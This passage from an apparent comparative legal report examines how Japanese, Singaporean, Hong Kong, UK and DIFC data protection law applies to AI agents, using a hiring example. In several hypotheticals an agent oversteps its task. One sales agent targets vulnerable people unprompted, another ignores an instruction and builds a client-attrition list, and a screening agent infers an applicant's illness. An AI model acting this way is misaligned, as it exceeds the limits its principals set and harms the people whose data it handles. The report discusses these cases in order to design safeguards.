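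The PPC also accepts that a cloud company is neither a third party nor a processor if, by contract and in practice, it does not handle the data it stores. Miyake doubts that this will often apply to generative AI, because the provider may analyse prompts, keep logs or investigate misuse. An agent is even less like a storage service, because its model has to use the text to plan the next step.

Until now, the APPI has restricted processors mainly through the client's duty to supervise them. The new Article 30-3 directly prohibits processors from handling data beyond what the entrusted work requires. According to Miyake, a processor would breach it by using the data to improve its own product, training a general model on the data, or mixing data from several clients. "Improving quality" will not be enough to justify such handling.

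Article 58-2 exempts processors from some duties if they follow a detailed contract and do not decide how to handle the data. The exemption is meant for services such as typing, printing and scanning. A supplier whose agent chooses its own steps could hardly claim that the contract fixed the method. The amendments include no transitional rule for existing processing contracts, so companies with long-term contracts will have to review them before the new duties begin.

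### Does Japan's statistics exemption help an agent?

Parliament passed the amendments on 10 July 2026, and most of them will take effect by July 2028. The most disputed one removes the need for consent when a company uses data for "statistical creation", which means analysing a large amount of information to find its trends or characteristics. The result must not be information about an individual, and the PPC must have specified the activity as one that poses little risk to people's rights. The government confirmed that AI development can qualify.

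The exemption has two parts. The first lets a company collect sensitive data that is already public. The second lets it give personal data, public or not, to another organisation that will use it only for statistical creation. The government accepted in parliament that the second part could cover unpublished medical histories with patients' names attached. An opposition proposal to exclude sensitive data failed in the upper house.

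Both organisations must publish their names and the planned work, and state in a written agreement that they are using the exemption. The recipient must keep the published details public for as long as it holds the data. It may use the data only for the planned work, and generally may not pass it on.

An expert told parliament that training a foundation model does not anonymise the data, because others may be able to recover some of it from the model. The government replied that the risk was very low because the law requires the result to be more general than anonymised data. But it accepted that no general technique can prove that a model no longer contains someone's data, and it decided against requiring prior approval or outside audits. The public therefore relies heavily on the developer's own safeguards.

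For agents, the decisive question is whether the output relates to a particular person. Miyake applies this test to several uses:

| Use of personal data | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Analysing the purchases of 100,000 people by age and region | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| Training a general language model | Possibly |
| Adapting a model to one person's preferences and past behaviour | Probably not |
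| Retrieving someone's records to answer a question about them | No, this needs another legal ground |
| Scoring a job candidate | Generally no |

The exemption might cover a software company that obtains 200,000 old job applications from ten employers and trains a model to recognise how people describe their skills. It does not cover an employer whose agent then uses the model to rank 400 applicants, because a ranking is about individuals. The software company also could not use the old applications to build an agent's memory of promising candidates.

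The exemption therefore helps the developer of an agent far more than its deployer. South Korea's new exception for AI development has the same limit but requires the regulator's approval, whereas Japan relies on publication. A deployer could use Japan's exemption for a purely statistical task, such as having an agent study which treatments lead to repeat hospital visits, but it would have to prevent the agent from keeping notes on individual patients.

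A less discussed amendment will probably help deployers more. It removes the need for consent when the circumstances make clear that a use of data is not against the person's will and does not harm their interests. The standard examples are a booking site that gives a guest's details to the hotel and a bank that sends a customer's details abroad with a payment. Agents routinely make such disclosures, which South Korea's rules complicate. The PPC still has to define the exception's limits. Miyake predicts that the test will be what the person would reasonably expect, and doubts that a line deep in the terms of use would be enough.

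The amendments also protect contact details, such as email addresses and online identifiers, that do not identify anyone on their own. Companies may not obtain them by deception or use them in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts. Miyake warns that a system designed to pick out and contact people who find it hard to refuse could break this rule. An AI sales agent told to maximise sales might start doing this without being asked.

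### The first surcharge under Japan's data protection law

The PPC has never been able to fine a company directly. Criminal penalties applied only if the company disobeyed an order. Under the amendments, the PPC can impose a surcharge if a case meets five conditions:

- The company committed one of the listed violations: certain improper uses of data, dishonest collection, unlawful disclosure to a third party, or misuse of the statistics exemption.
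- It received money or another benefit for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- More than 1,000 people are affected.

The surcharge corresponds to what the company received. Repeat offenders will pay more, and companies that report themselves will pay less. The government still has to set the calculation method by Cabinet Order, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026). In its tax reform request for fiscal 2027, the PPC asked that companies not be allowed to deduct the surcharge from taxable income, because a deduction would defeat the surcharge's purpose.

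If a recruitment platform's agent compiles profiles of 5,000 people and sells them to employers without consent, the PPC could take the proceeds. But an employer whose agent misuses the data of 400 applicants is below the threshold, and nobody paid it for the violation. The list also omits poor security and the internal use of data for a new purpose, and the latter is one of the most likely breaches by an agent.

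Even where the surcharge applies, it may deter too little. If the platform earns 10 million yen and has a one in five chance of being caught, it loses 2 million on average and keeps the rest. China's fines, by contrast, can reach 5% of turnover. Japan's government called the surcharge a "small start" and promised to review its level and scope.

Reasonable care will probably be the main defence. The government said that a company sharing data under the statistics exemption cannot simply accept the recipient's account of the planned use. By the same logic, a deployer should not rely on a supplier's assurance that an agent respects purpose limits. A deployer that had tested the agent and restricted its access would have a stronger defence.

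The PPC will also be able to order a company to notify the people affected. It will be able to ask others, such as the cloud company hosting a service, to help stop a violation. Parliament did not let consumer groups sue over violations, so a rejected applicant will gain little from the stronger enforcement.

### What is binding in Singapore

Singapore has one binding law in this field and three recent documents that explain or supplement it:

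| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) | Binding | Consent, purpose, accuracy, security, access and correction |
| Guidelines on generative AI, July 2026 | The regulator's advice on complying with the PDPA | Duties of developers and deployers |
| Governance framework for agents, version 1.5, May 2026 | Voluntary good practice | Access limits, agents' identities, human approval, testing |
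| Discussion paper on legal responsibility, May 2026 | A summary of experts' views | Who should pay when an agent causes harm |

The PDPA normally requires consent, but it has broad exceptions. Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data* (2024) describes one for legitimate interests, which can apply, for example, when an organisation uses AI to detect or prevent illegal activity. The Act also allows organisations to use personal data without consent when necessary to assess whether someone is suitable for a job. This exception is probably the Act's most important provision for an AI agent used in hiring.

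Another exception covers publicly available data. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) reports that, under the Personal Data Protection Commission's (PDPC) guidelines on generative AI, a login or paywall does not by itself make data private. The organisation must consider what the barrier is for, how hard it is to pass, and whether the data is freely available elsewhere. The June draft gave the example of a large open forum, which may be public even if users have to register.

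Singapore's exception for publicly available data removes only the need for consent, whereas India's exemption, which depends on who published the data, takes the data out of India's Act altogether. When it is debatable whether data behind a barrier is public, an organisation that uses it to develop a model must record its reasons. An agent can open hundreds of pages in one run, so its deployer would be wise to decide in advance which kinds of site the agent may use.

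A company needs fresh consent to use data in a materially different way that a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. In the guidelines, this rule covers AI development, but the same reasoning applies to a deployed agent that finds a new use for old records.

### Why the deployer carries most of the responsibility

The guidelines distinguish between model providers, system providers and system deployers. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) explains that deployers are primarily responsible for ensuring that a system meets their obligations under the PDPA. Deployers should also review a system's safeguards regularly, especially if it is an agent.

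If a clinic hires a software company to set up an appointment agent, the clinic is the deployer. The software company is a "data intermediary", Singapore's term for a processor, while it handles patients' messages for the clinic. If the company behind the model collects those messages to develop its own products, it has the full duties of a controller for that use. Singapore's guidance is therefore fairly clear about who is responsible, though it is only advice. South Korea's planned guide has yet to settle that question.

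This is harder on a small deployer such as the clinic, which has to answer for a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect. The guidelines only encourage suppliers to share information about their safeguards, so the clinic should secure that information by contract. If the supplier refuses, the clinic should choose another product or give the agent less data.

Agents also create new data for the deployer to protect. The June draft listed prompts, outputs and records of what an agent and its tools did, according to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026). Rajah & Tann's *PDPC Proposes New Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* notes that the draft also called for deployers of agents to weigh privacy against usefulness and referred them to the governance framework for details.

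People can ask to see and correct their data even after an organisation has used it in generative AI. The PDPC accepts that these requests are difficult to meet when the data is part of a trained model, but expects organisations to meet them where reasonable, for instance when the data is in a database that the system searches. An agent's long-term memory is usually closer to such a database than to a trained model, so a deployer would struggle to argue that it cannot find or correct an agent's notes about a customer.

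### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital industry agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It recommends technical barriers over instructions, because an agent with access to a file may open it after misreading an instruction not to. IMDA published version 1.5 after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version.

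Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it. As a rule, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. For example, a junior recruiter who may not see staff medical records should not be able to give an agent access to them. IMDA acknowledges that current login systems handle this badly when one agent works for several people with different permissions.

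The framework recommends human approval in four kinds of situation:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or paying someone
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval

The third could cover reading or combining data, which the usual approval points in South Korea's survey did not cover. It works only if the deployer defines the task narrowly enough for the system to detect when the agent goes outside it.

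IMDA is also concerned about reviewers who approve everything. It advises companies to keep approval requests short, state the risk clearly and require a written reason for the riskiest actions. It also advises them to track how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. These records would reveal a reviewer who approves 380 rejections in a minute, although a low rate of overruling could also mean that the agent is doing well.

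In one of the framework's case studies, agents at a private bank owned by Singapore's OCBC read customers' tax and company documents and draft memos on the sources of their wealth. The agents start only when a set procedure calls them and do not decide whether to accept a customer. Staff check the documents' figures and the final memo. The case shows that a company can restrict agents to narrow steps and still find them useful. The case study includes no figures on how many mistakes the staff catch.

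### What the responsibility paper leaves open

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports the discussions of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. It concerns compensation under private law, expressly excludes data protection law and makes no policy recommendations. But it states that technology-neutral laws, including data protection law, still bind people who act through agents. This supports the PDPC's focus on deployers.

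Most of the group thought contract law and negligence could deal with many cases. A rejected job applicant would find both difficult to use. She is not a party to the contract between the employer and the AI agent's supplier, so she ordinarily cannot enforce it. To succeed in negligence, she would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused her a loss the law recognises. Even if she proved that the agent had misread her CV, the employer could argue that it would have hired someone else anyway.

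The group did not settle who should pay when everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did something unforeseeable. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would spare victims a dispute between several technology companies, but the group worried that it could create liability without clear limits and make others less careful. Data protection law partly avoids this problem, because a deployer can breach the purpose and accuracy rules even if nobody can prove a financial loss.

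### Hong Kong's six principles applied to agents

Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance contains six binding data protection principles. In August 2026 the PCPD published guidance that applies each of them to agents:

| Principle | What the law requires | What the guidance advises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Only necessary data, for a lawful purpose that people know about | Fence off the systems an agent may access, and mention the agent in the collection notice |
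| 2. Accuracy and retention | Practicable steps to keep data accurate and delete it when no longer necessary | Use human review, and set maximum periods for conversations and memory |
| 3. Use | No new purpose without consent | Define the agent's purposes and when a human must oversee it |
| 4. Security | Protection from unauthorised or accidental access, loss or use | Grant minimum access, check plugins and keep logs |
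| 5. Openness | Accessible policies on the data held and its main uses | Consider stating the regions where the data is stored or processed |
| 6. Access and correction | Ways for people to see and correct their data | Choose agents that can find and correct one person's data |

The third principle is the strictest for agents. A purpose counts as new unless it is the original one or directly related to it. Suppose an insurer gives an agent access to claims files to process claims. Comparing two files to see whether someone has claimed twice for the same accident is probably directly related. Searching the files for customers who might buy more insurance is a new purpose, even though the agent needs no further access to do it. The insurer therefore has to control the tasks it gives the agent as well as the files the agent can access.

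The guidance treats an agent's memory as a retention problem. Its checklist tells organisations to review long-term memory regularly and manage its contents by hand, which is realistic for one office assistant but not for an agent with a million customers. Maximum retention periods with automatic deletion would work better at that scale, but the guidance doesn't suggest how long they should be.

The PCPD also wants logs of what an agent did and when, the tools it used, the data it accessed and the reasons for its decisions. Such logs can undermine deletion. If an organisation deletes a mention of a customer's illness from the agent's memory but leaves it in the log, it still holds the data. The organisation could reduce the problem by logging which record the agent opened without copying the contents.

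To improve accuracy, the guidance suggests prompting the model to reason in steps, letting it look up information, training it for the context, and having a human review the output. These measures will not help equally. Looking up records reduces invented facts, but the agent may find the file of someone else with the same name and reason correctly from it. A human who compares the file with the application is more likely to notice the mistake. The PCPD also warns that one agent can pass a false statement to others, so the check should happen before the agent shares its output.

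The guidance advises organisations to keep final control over decisions that may significantly affect individuals. These include high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as approving the transfer of personal data to third parties, permanently deleting it or changing a system's configuration. This advice appears under security and risk assessment, and the guidance mentions no matching right for the people affected. An applicant could point out that the employer ignored official advice, but could not use the guidance to demand a human decision.

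### The hiring example under the three laws

None of the three laws generally requires the employer to write an impact assessment before its agent starts, although Hong Kong's guidance recommends assessing the risks before and during use.

| Agent's step | Japan | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the CVs | Allowed for the stated purpose | Allowed by consent or the exception for assessing job applicants | Allowed if the employer gave notice and the data is necessary |
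| Searching the customer database | Needs consent | Possibly allowed if necessary to assess the applicant | Needs consent |
| Searching the web | Mostly allowed for the stated purpose, with stricter rules for sensitive data | No consent needed for public data | Allowed only for necessary data |
| Inferring an illness | Legally uncertain | No special rule for health data | No special rule for health data |
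| Keeping notes for later vacancies | Depends on the stated purpose | Depends on the purpose and on continued need | Depends on the stated purpose and on continued need |
| Rejecting 380 people | No right to refuse or to a human review | No right to refuse or to a human review | No right to refuse or to a human review |
| Using a model abroad | Needs consent or equivalent safeguards | Needs comparable protection abroad | Needs safeguards, usually by contract |

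As under the laws of the other countries, the employer should keep the agent out of the general mailbox.

Japan and Hong Kong treat recruitment as a new purpose for the sales records in an employer's customer database. In Singapore, the employer could argue that the exception for assessing applicants covers this use, but it would have to show that old purchases are necessary for the assessment and that a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. It probably couldn't show this for most jobs.

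All three laws protect the applicant least against the agent's inference that she is ill. Japan requires consent to collect health data, but it is doubtful whether an agent "collects" a fact it has inferred. The resolutions in parliament mention companies inferring people's beliefs from browsing and purchases, but call only for further study. In Singapore and Hong Kong, the applicant would have to argue that the inference was inaccurate, excessive or unrelated to the job. That is easiest if the inference is wrong. A correct inference could do just as much damage, but the general rules give her less to rely on.

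A rejected applicant's best remedy is to request her data and look for mistakes, such as details taken from a web page about someone else. Singapore limits even this access, because the PDPA exempts opinions that an organisation keeps solely to assess someone's suitability for a job. An employer could claim that the exemption covers the agent's note that she is "unreliable". It would have a weaker case for withholding the facts behind the note, because they are not opinions.

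The model company again needs its own justification to train its own products on the applications. Japan's statistics exemption might provide one once it takes effect, but only if both companies announce the plan and the training produces no information about individual applicants.

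## The United Kingdom: automated decisions allowed, with safeguards

In the United Kingdom, an organisation may now let an AI agent make a serious decision about someone if that person can find out about it, respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Until February 2026 the law mostly prohibited such decisions. The main rules are in the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's GDPR that the country kept when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. The employer in Lisbon that screens applicants in London gains little from the change, because it must also comply with the EU's GDPR.

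### How the near-ban became four safeguards

The old Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The text, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Necessity was hard to show. An employer with 400 applications could hardly claim that it had to automate the rejections, since two people could read them in a few days.

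An organisation may now rely on almost any legal basis for a solely automated decision, including legitimate interest. It may not use the new basis of "recognised" legitimate interests, which covers a short list of purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. That basis does not require the organisation to weigh its interest against the person's.

In return, Article 22C requires the controller to have measures that:

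- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention from the controller
- let the person contest it

An applicant makes representations when she explains a gap in her CV, and contests the decision when she argues that the result is wrong. Article 22C sets no deadline for the employer's answer, does not suspend the decision in the meantime and does not require the human to change anything. Ministers can add such details by regulation. Still, the safeguards are stronger than Brazil's right to a review, which another program may carry out. An employer also cannot remove them by mentioning its agent in the application form, which is enough to remove the right to refuse in South Korea. Breaching Article 22B or 22C can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

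### Which decisions count

The safeguards apply only if a decision is both significant and solely automated. A significant decision has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. The ICO's draft guidance on these terms, published on 31 March 2026, defines a similarly significant effect as an equivalent impact on someone's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices", according to the law firm Wiggin. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. Using AI to summarise a meeting would rarely qualify.

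A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). A manager who rejects an applicant mainly because an agent labelled her unreliable has a weak case that the human involvement was meaningful.

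The ICO advises organisations to examine the decision, its effect and the human's role together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may check for human involvement at the wrong stage. For example, an employer that thinks the only decision is whom to hire will point to the manager who held the interviews and overlook the applicants the agent had already rejected on its own.

This mistake seems to be common. According to Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it. That sample is too small to show how widespread the problem is.

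Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and types of decision that do or do not count as similarly significant. A minister could therefore require a reviewer to read each application, or declare that a quick approval is enough.

The police and the intelligence services have separate rules. The police can withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, whether or not the person affected asks. For the intelligence services, a decision is not automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An agent that paused briefly for objections might therefore fall outside the rules on automated decisions, even if nobody ever objected.

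### The stricter rule for sensitive data

Article 22B still prohibits organisations from making significant decisions by solely automated means when those decisions are based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, which the UK GDPR calls special category data. There are two exceptions. The first applies when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies when the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the sensitive data is also necessary for a substantial public interest recognised in law.

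The word "partly" makes this rule demanding for agents, because if an agent weighs twenty facts about a person, one medical fact among them is enough to trigger the prohibition. The deployer may not be able to tell afterwards whether that fact made a difference, since the reasons a language model gives for an answer do not always reflect how it was produced. It is therefore safer to withhold the fact from the agent than to try to prove that the agent ignored it.

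### Useful automation or a burden on individuals?

The government presented the change as a way to let organisations automate more decisions while keeping protections for individuals. The law firm Freshfields sees new opportunities for businesses to use AI. According to the ICO's draft guidance, the expected benefits are faster decisions, more consistent criteria that an organisation can audit, and an easier way for small companies to grow. For example, a customer who wants a refund may well prefer to get an answer from an AI agent in ten seconds than wait ten days for a human to decide.

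While the bill was going through Parliament, critics objected that people were losing the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. The old rule required the organisation to show that an exception applied, whereas now the person affected has to read the notice, understand what happened and object. The ICO warns in its draft guidance that people in financial difficulty, people with certain disabilities and children may be less able to challenge a decision. Complaining to the ICO may not help much either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action.

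The ICO's interviews with employers weaken both arguments. The near-ban was still in force when the interviews took place, yet it had evidently not stopped employers from automating rejections. It probably deterred careful organisations more than careless ones. But an employer that doesn't realise it is making automated decisions will not offer the new safeguards either. The government's case is most convincing where a mistake is easy to reverse, as with a refund. It is much weaker in recruitment, where someone else may have started the job by the time a challenge succeeds.

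### The January 2026 report on agents

The ICO published a report on agentic AI on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the report expressly states it is not "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations". It creates no duties of its own, but the UK GDPR duties it discusses are binding.

The ICO considers it essential to identify at least one controller, but the report does not assign a role to each company in the supply chain. The ICO notes that deployers can often choose which actions an agent may take and what information it may access. But it expects suppliers to make their agents suitable before selling them, because members of the public can rarely correct a faulty one.

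A lettings company that vets tenants with a software supplier's agent is a controller, and the supplier is normally its processor. This division becomes unreliable if the agent can add new services during a task, because the lettings company may not know who has received the data. A fixed list of approved services would largely solve that problem. The ICO's later report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), adds that organisations need evidence of a supplier's data sources, purposes and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone.

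The ICO wants a purpose for each stage of processing, during development as well as use, even for a general assistant, but it does not prescribe how narrow each purpose must be. "Helping the user" would allow almost anything. A developer could instead state a purpose for each kind of task, so that the assistant reads the calendar to arrange meetings and opens bank statements only to prepare a tax return. Some people the ICO consulted suggested that users could give an agent access to more information as it proves reliable. That would give users more control, though an agent's success with a calendar is poor evidence that it will handle bank records properly. It also would not protect the friends and colleagues whose messages the agent reads.

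The ICO expects organisations to assess beforehand whether an agent could infer sensitive data. If it could, the organisation can either use technical measures to prevent the inference, or find a legal basis and a special condition for using sensitive data and warn people that the agent may infer it. Consent is difficult to rely on unless people have a real choice, for instance because the service also works without the sensitive data.

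The report also describes "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent invents a plausible fact and stores it in a database or passes it to another agent, which then relies on it. In the ICO's example, a lettings company's agent judges a tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the agent has drawn on many datasets and added its own inferences, the company may struggle to find the original error and everything that followed from it. Dividing the work among specialised agents might improve accuracy, but would make it harder to see which agent used which data. A company could limit the damage by recording the source of every fact an agent passes on and not letting agents treat each other's conclusions as verified.

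Finally, the ICO considers how agents might protect privacy. Many organisations have a data protection officer (DPO), who monitors whether they comply with the law. Employees can start an agent for one task and shut it down before the officer hears of it. The ICO describes possible "DPO agents" that would look for such new uses of data, assess suppliers and detect breaches, under the officer's direction. A DPO agent could check far more activity than one officer can, but it would need wide access to the organisation's data and could make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents it monitors. The ICO has invited developers of privacy-protecting agents to work with its regulatory sandbox, a programme for testing new products with its help.

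### The guidance and code still to come

The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner on 30 September 2026 and has the same powers, according to the DCMS announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still uses the initials ICO. It has not finished its guidance on automated decisions, although consultation on the draft closed in May (ICO, 2026). It must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as the law firm Edwin Coe explains. In November the ICO still listed both as forthcoming.

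According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the ICO's request for evidence on AI agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026 and set out its current, non-binding interpretation of the law. The responses will inform the statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) reports 30 requests from the ICO, grouped under six themes. They include what developers should tell deployers about controller and processor roles, how logs can support decisions made in several stages, and how organisations have assessed whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. These are largely the questions that the January report left open. The ICO is firmer about who is responsible for an agent. Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers,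 turns to AI agents* (2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### The hiring example under the UK GDPR

The employer with 400 applicants will almost certainly have to write an impact assessment before it starts using its agent. The UK GDPR requires one when a use of data is likely to create a high risk to people, and using automated evaluation to reject hundreds of applicants is a clear case.

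As in Brazil, the agent can read the CVs and a referee's letter, but the employer should not give it access to the rest of the mailbox or the old customer database. The agent may consult a public professional profile on the basis of legitimate interest, but the employer must tell applicants within a reasonable period that it has collected data about them from another source.

The employer may keep the agent's notes for later vacancies only if it has told the applicants, has a legal basis and sets a reasonable time limit. Applicants can ask to see the notes and have errors corrected. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so an applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected more easily than the opinion that she is "unreliable".

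The employer can send the applications to a model abroad if the government has approved the destination country or if the employer uses the ICO's standard contract. The test for whether the model company is a processor or a controller is the same as in Brazil.

The ordinary rejections are lawful if the employer provides the four safeguards. The employer must tell applicants that the decision was automated and how to challenge it, so a standard letter about the high number of strong candidates would not be enough. The employer also needs someone with the time and authority to reverse a rejection. According to Mondaq, the ICO expects employers to test for bias regularly, including through monthly reviews. An applicant who gets no proper answer can complain to the ICO or sue for compensation, including for distress.

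If the agent gave any weight to the illness it inferred about an applicant, however, Article 22B prohibits a solely automated rejection. A consent box in the application form would hardly help the employer, because the consent would have to cover all the data behind the decision, and applicants can rarely give it freely. The exception for substantial public interest would not cover an ordinary vacancy. The same should apply if the agent guessed wrong, since it would still have used the guess as information about her health.

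Having a manager make the decision would satisfy Article 22B, but the employer would still need a special condition to use the inference, which is health data, and it appears to have none. It should delete the inference and have a manager assess her application without it, because the agent could repeat the inference if run again. The employer must also check the other 379 rejections for similar inferences. If it cannot rule them out from its logs, it cannot show that those rejections were lawful either.

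## Dubai's financial centre: a data protection rule written for autonomous systems

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) has had a data protection rule for autonomous systems since September 2023, while the UK's regulator is still working out how general rules apply to AI agents. The DIFC's rule, Regulation 10, makes whoever benefits from such a system responsible for it and limits the purposes the system may set for itself. It is hard to judge how well the rule works because no case under it appears to be public.

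The DIFC is a free zone in Dubai for financial and other businesses. Federal and Dubai law created it in 2004, and it passed its first data protection law that year, according to its *Commissioner of Data Protection* page. It has its own courts and company law, but United Arab Emirates (UAE) criminal law still applies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*. DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2022), first enacted in 2020, resembles the GDPR. It treats the rest of the UAE as a foreign country, so a company in the DIFC that sends personal data to an office elsewhere in Dubai is exporting it.

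The law covers companies incorporated in the zone, and others that process data there under a "stable arrangement". Since July 2025, even a one-off contract may count, according to Hadef & Partners' *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*. But the zone dropped a proposal to cover anyone who offers services to people there or monitors them. So an employer in Lisbon that runs its agent from Portugal is probably outside the law, unless, for instance, a recruiter collects CVs for it in the zone.

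### Which systems and companies the rule covers

The consultation paper that proposed the rule, DIFC's *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), called it a "small but important first step". The zone's authority thought generative AI was still poorly understood, so it chose to regulate how companies use personal data in AI systems rather than the algorithms themselves.

The final text, in DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), covers any machine-based system that operates at least semi-autonomously, can process personal data for purposes set by humans or by the system itself, and produces output from that data. An agent that ranks job applicants clearly qualifies. The accompanying guidance excludes programs that humans control completely, such as one that applies fixed weights to fixed fields, but the law's general rules on automated decisions still apply to them.

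A system that sets its own purposes might have no controller in the usual sense. Regulation 10 therefore gives a controller's duties to the "deployer", meaning anyone under whose authority or for whose benefit the system runs, or who benefits from its output. The guidance compares the system to an employee whose actions an employer may be liable for.

This definition is wider than the usual meaning of deployer. If a fund manager buys a shortlist of candidates that a recruitment agency's AI agent compiled, both companies could be deployers, even if the fund manager has never seen the agent. The definition makes it hard to avoid responsibility by outsourcing, but it could also cover companies with no practical control over the system.

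An "operator" is a provider that runs or supervises the system for a deployer, and it has a processor's duties. A developer that only sells the software is neither an operator nor a deployer. However, Regulation 10 prohibits anyone from commercially providing a system that does not meet its rules on purposes and design, so a developer can breach it directly. In Brazil and the UK, by contrast, it is uncertain how far a developer is responsible.

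### What people can find out

When a website or app uses an autonomous system, the deployer or operator must give users a notice at first use. It must explain:

- which processing humans do not start, control or direct
- the purposes humans have set, and the limits within which the system can set others
- what the system produces and how the company uses it
- the system's design principles, safeguards and any codes or certificates it follows
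- how using the system affects people's rights

A company must, for example, warn people if it will be unable to correct or delete their data. If it gave a clear warning and collected the data directly from the person, it does not have to make corrections or deletions that are technically infeasible. A company that trained a model on customers' messages might rely on this exception. As in Singapore, technical difficulty would rarely excuse a company from correcting or deleting data in an agent's long-term memory.

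People affected by a system can ask for an assessment of the risks and for evidence of what makes the system seek human intervention when its processing may be unfair or discriminatory. A system can seek intervention for this reason only if it detects the possible unfairness, which an agent may fail to do. A deployer would do better to use a separate program that stops the agent when, for instance, it rejects far more women than men. Companies may redact the evidence to protect their intellectual property, but must show the full version to the Commissioner of Data Protection, the zone's regulator.

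The company must also provide a register on request. The register lists the system's uses and why they are necessary, whether the system makes solely automated decisions, who receives the data and where those recipients are. Any "relevant party" may request it, but Regulation 10 does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a trade union or a journalist would qualify.

### When an agent sets its own sub-goals

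Article 9 of the law contains ordinary purpose limitation, which governs what a company does with data. Regulation 10 adds a requirement for the system itself, which must be able to process personal data only for purposes that humans have set or approved, or that it sets within human-defined principles and limits. Under the guidance, people should "hard code" these principles in detail so that the system cannot change them.

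Suppose a wealth manager tells an agent to prepare a client's annual review. The agent sets itself sub-goals, such as fetching the client's account statements and comparing this year's returns with last year's. These serve a purpose that a human set, so they cause no difficulty. The agent then notices that the client has been moving money elsewhere and starts a list of clients who may be about to leave.

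The list serves a new purpose. Regulation 10 allows that purpose only if someone approves it or the firm's principles let the agent set purposes of this kind. Article 9 also requires the list to be compatible with the reasons the firm collected the statements, even if a manager has approved the new purpose.

A company breaches ordinary purpose limitation by misusing data, but it can breach Regulation 10 by deploying an agent that is capable of setting itself a forbidden purpose, even if the agent never does so. The Commissioner could therefore step in before anyone is harmed.

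Few agents built on language models could meet this standard if it is read literally. The wealth manager can hard-code which files the agent may open, but this can't block the list without also blocking the review, because both need the same statements. The wealth manager can then only instruct the agent not to make the list, and the agent might not follow that instruction. The guidance is not binding, so the Commissioner might accept a combination of instructions, restricted access and monitoring.

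Regulation 10 also does not specify when a sub-goal becomes a purpose of its own. A firm could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the tasks an agent may take on and requiring human approval for any others.

### Certification and the Autonomous Systems Officer

An autonomous system may be put to certain high-risk uses only if humans set or approve every purpose, the Commissioner has issued audit and certification requirements, the system meets them, and the deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer. Regulation 10 requires all of these conditions, although Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) presents them as alternatives.

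The law defines high-risk processing in four ways, but the certification rule refers to only one: the use of new or different technology that materially increases the risk to people or makes their rights harder to exercise. The rule omits automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, which describes recruitment and lending much better. The words "or different" would weaken a bank's argument that agents are no longer new, because an agent differs greatly from the staff or software it replaces.

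The officer's role resembles that of a data protection officer, who must be able to act independently, report to senior management and have unrestricted access to the necessary information. An expert advisory committee was to help define the job and design the certification process, according to the zone's own account in the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024).

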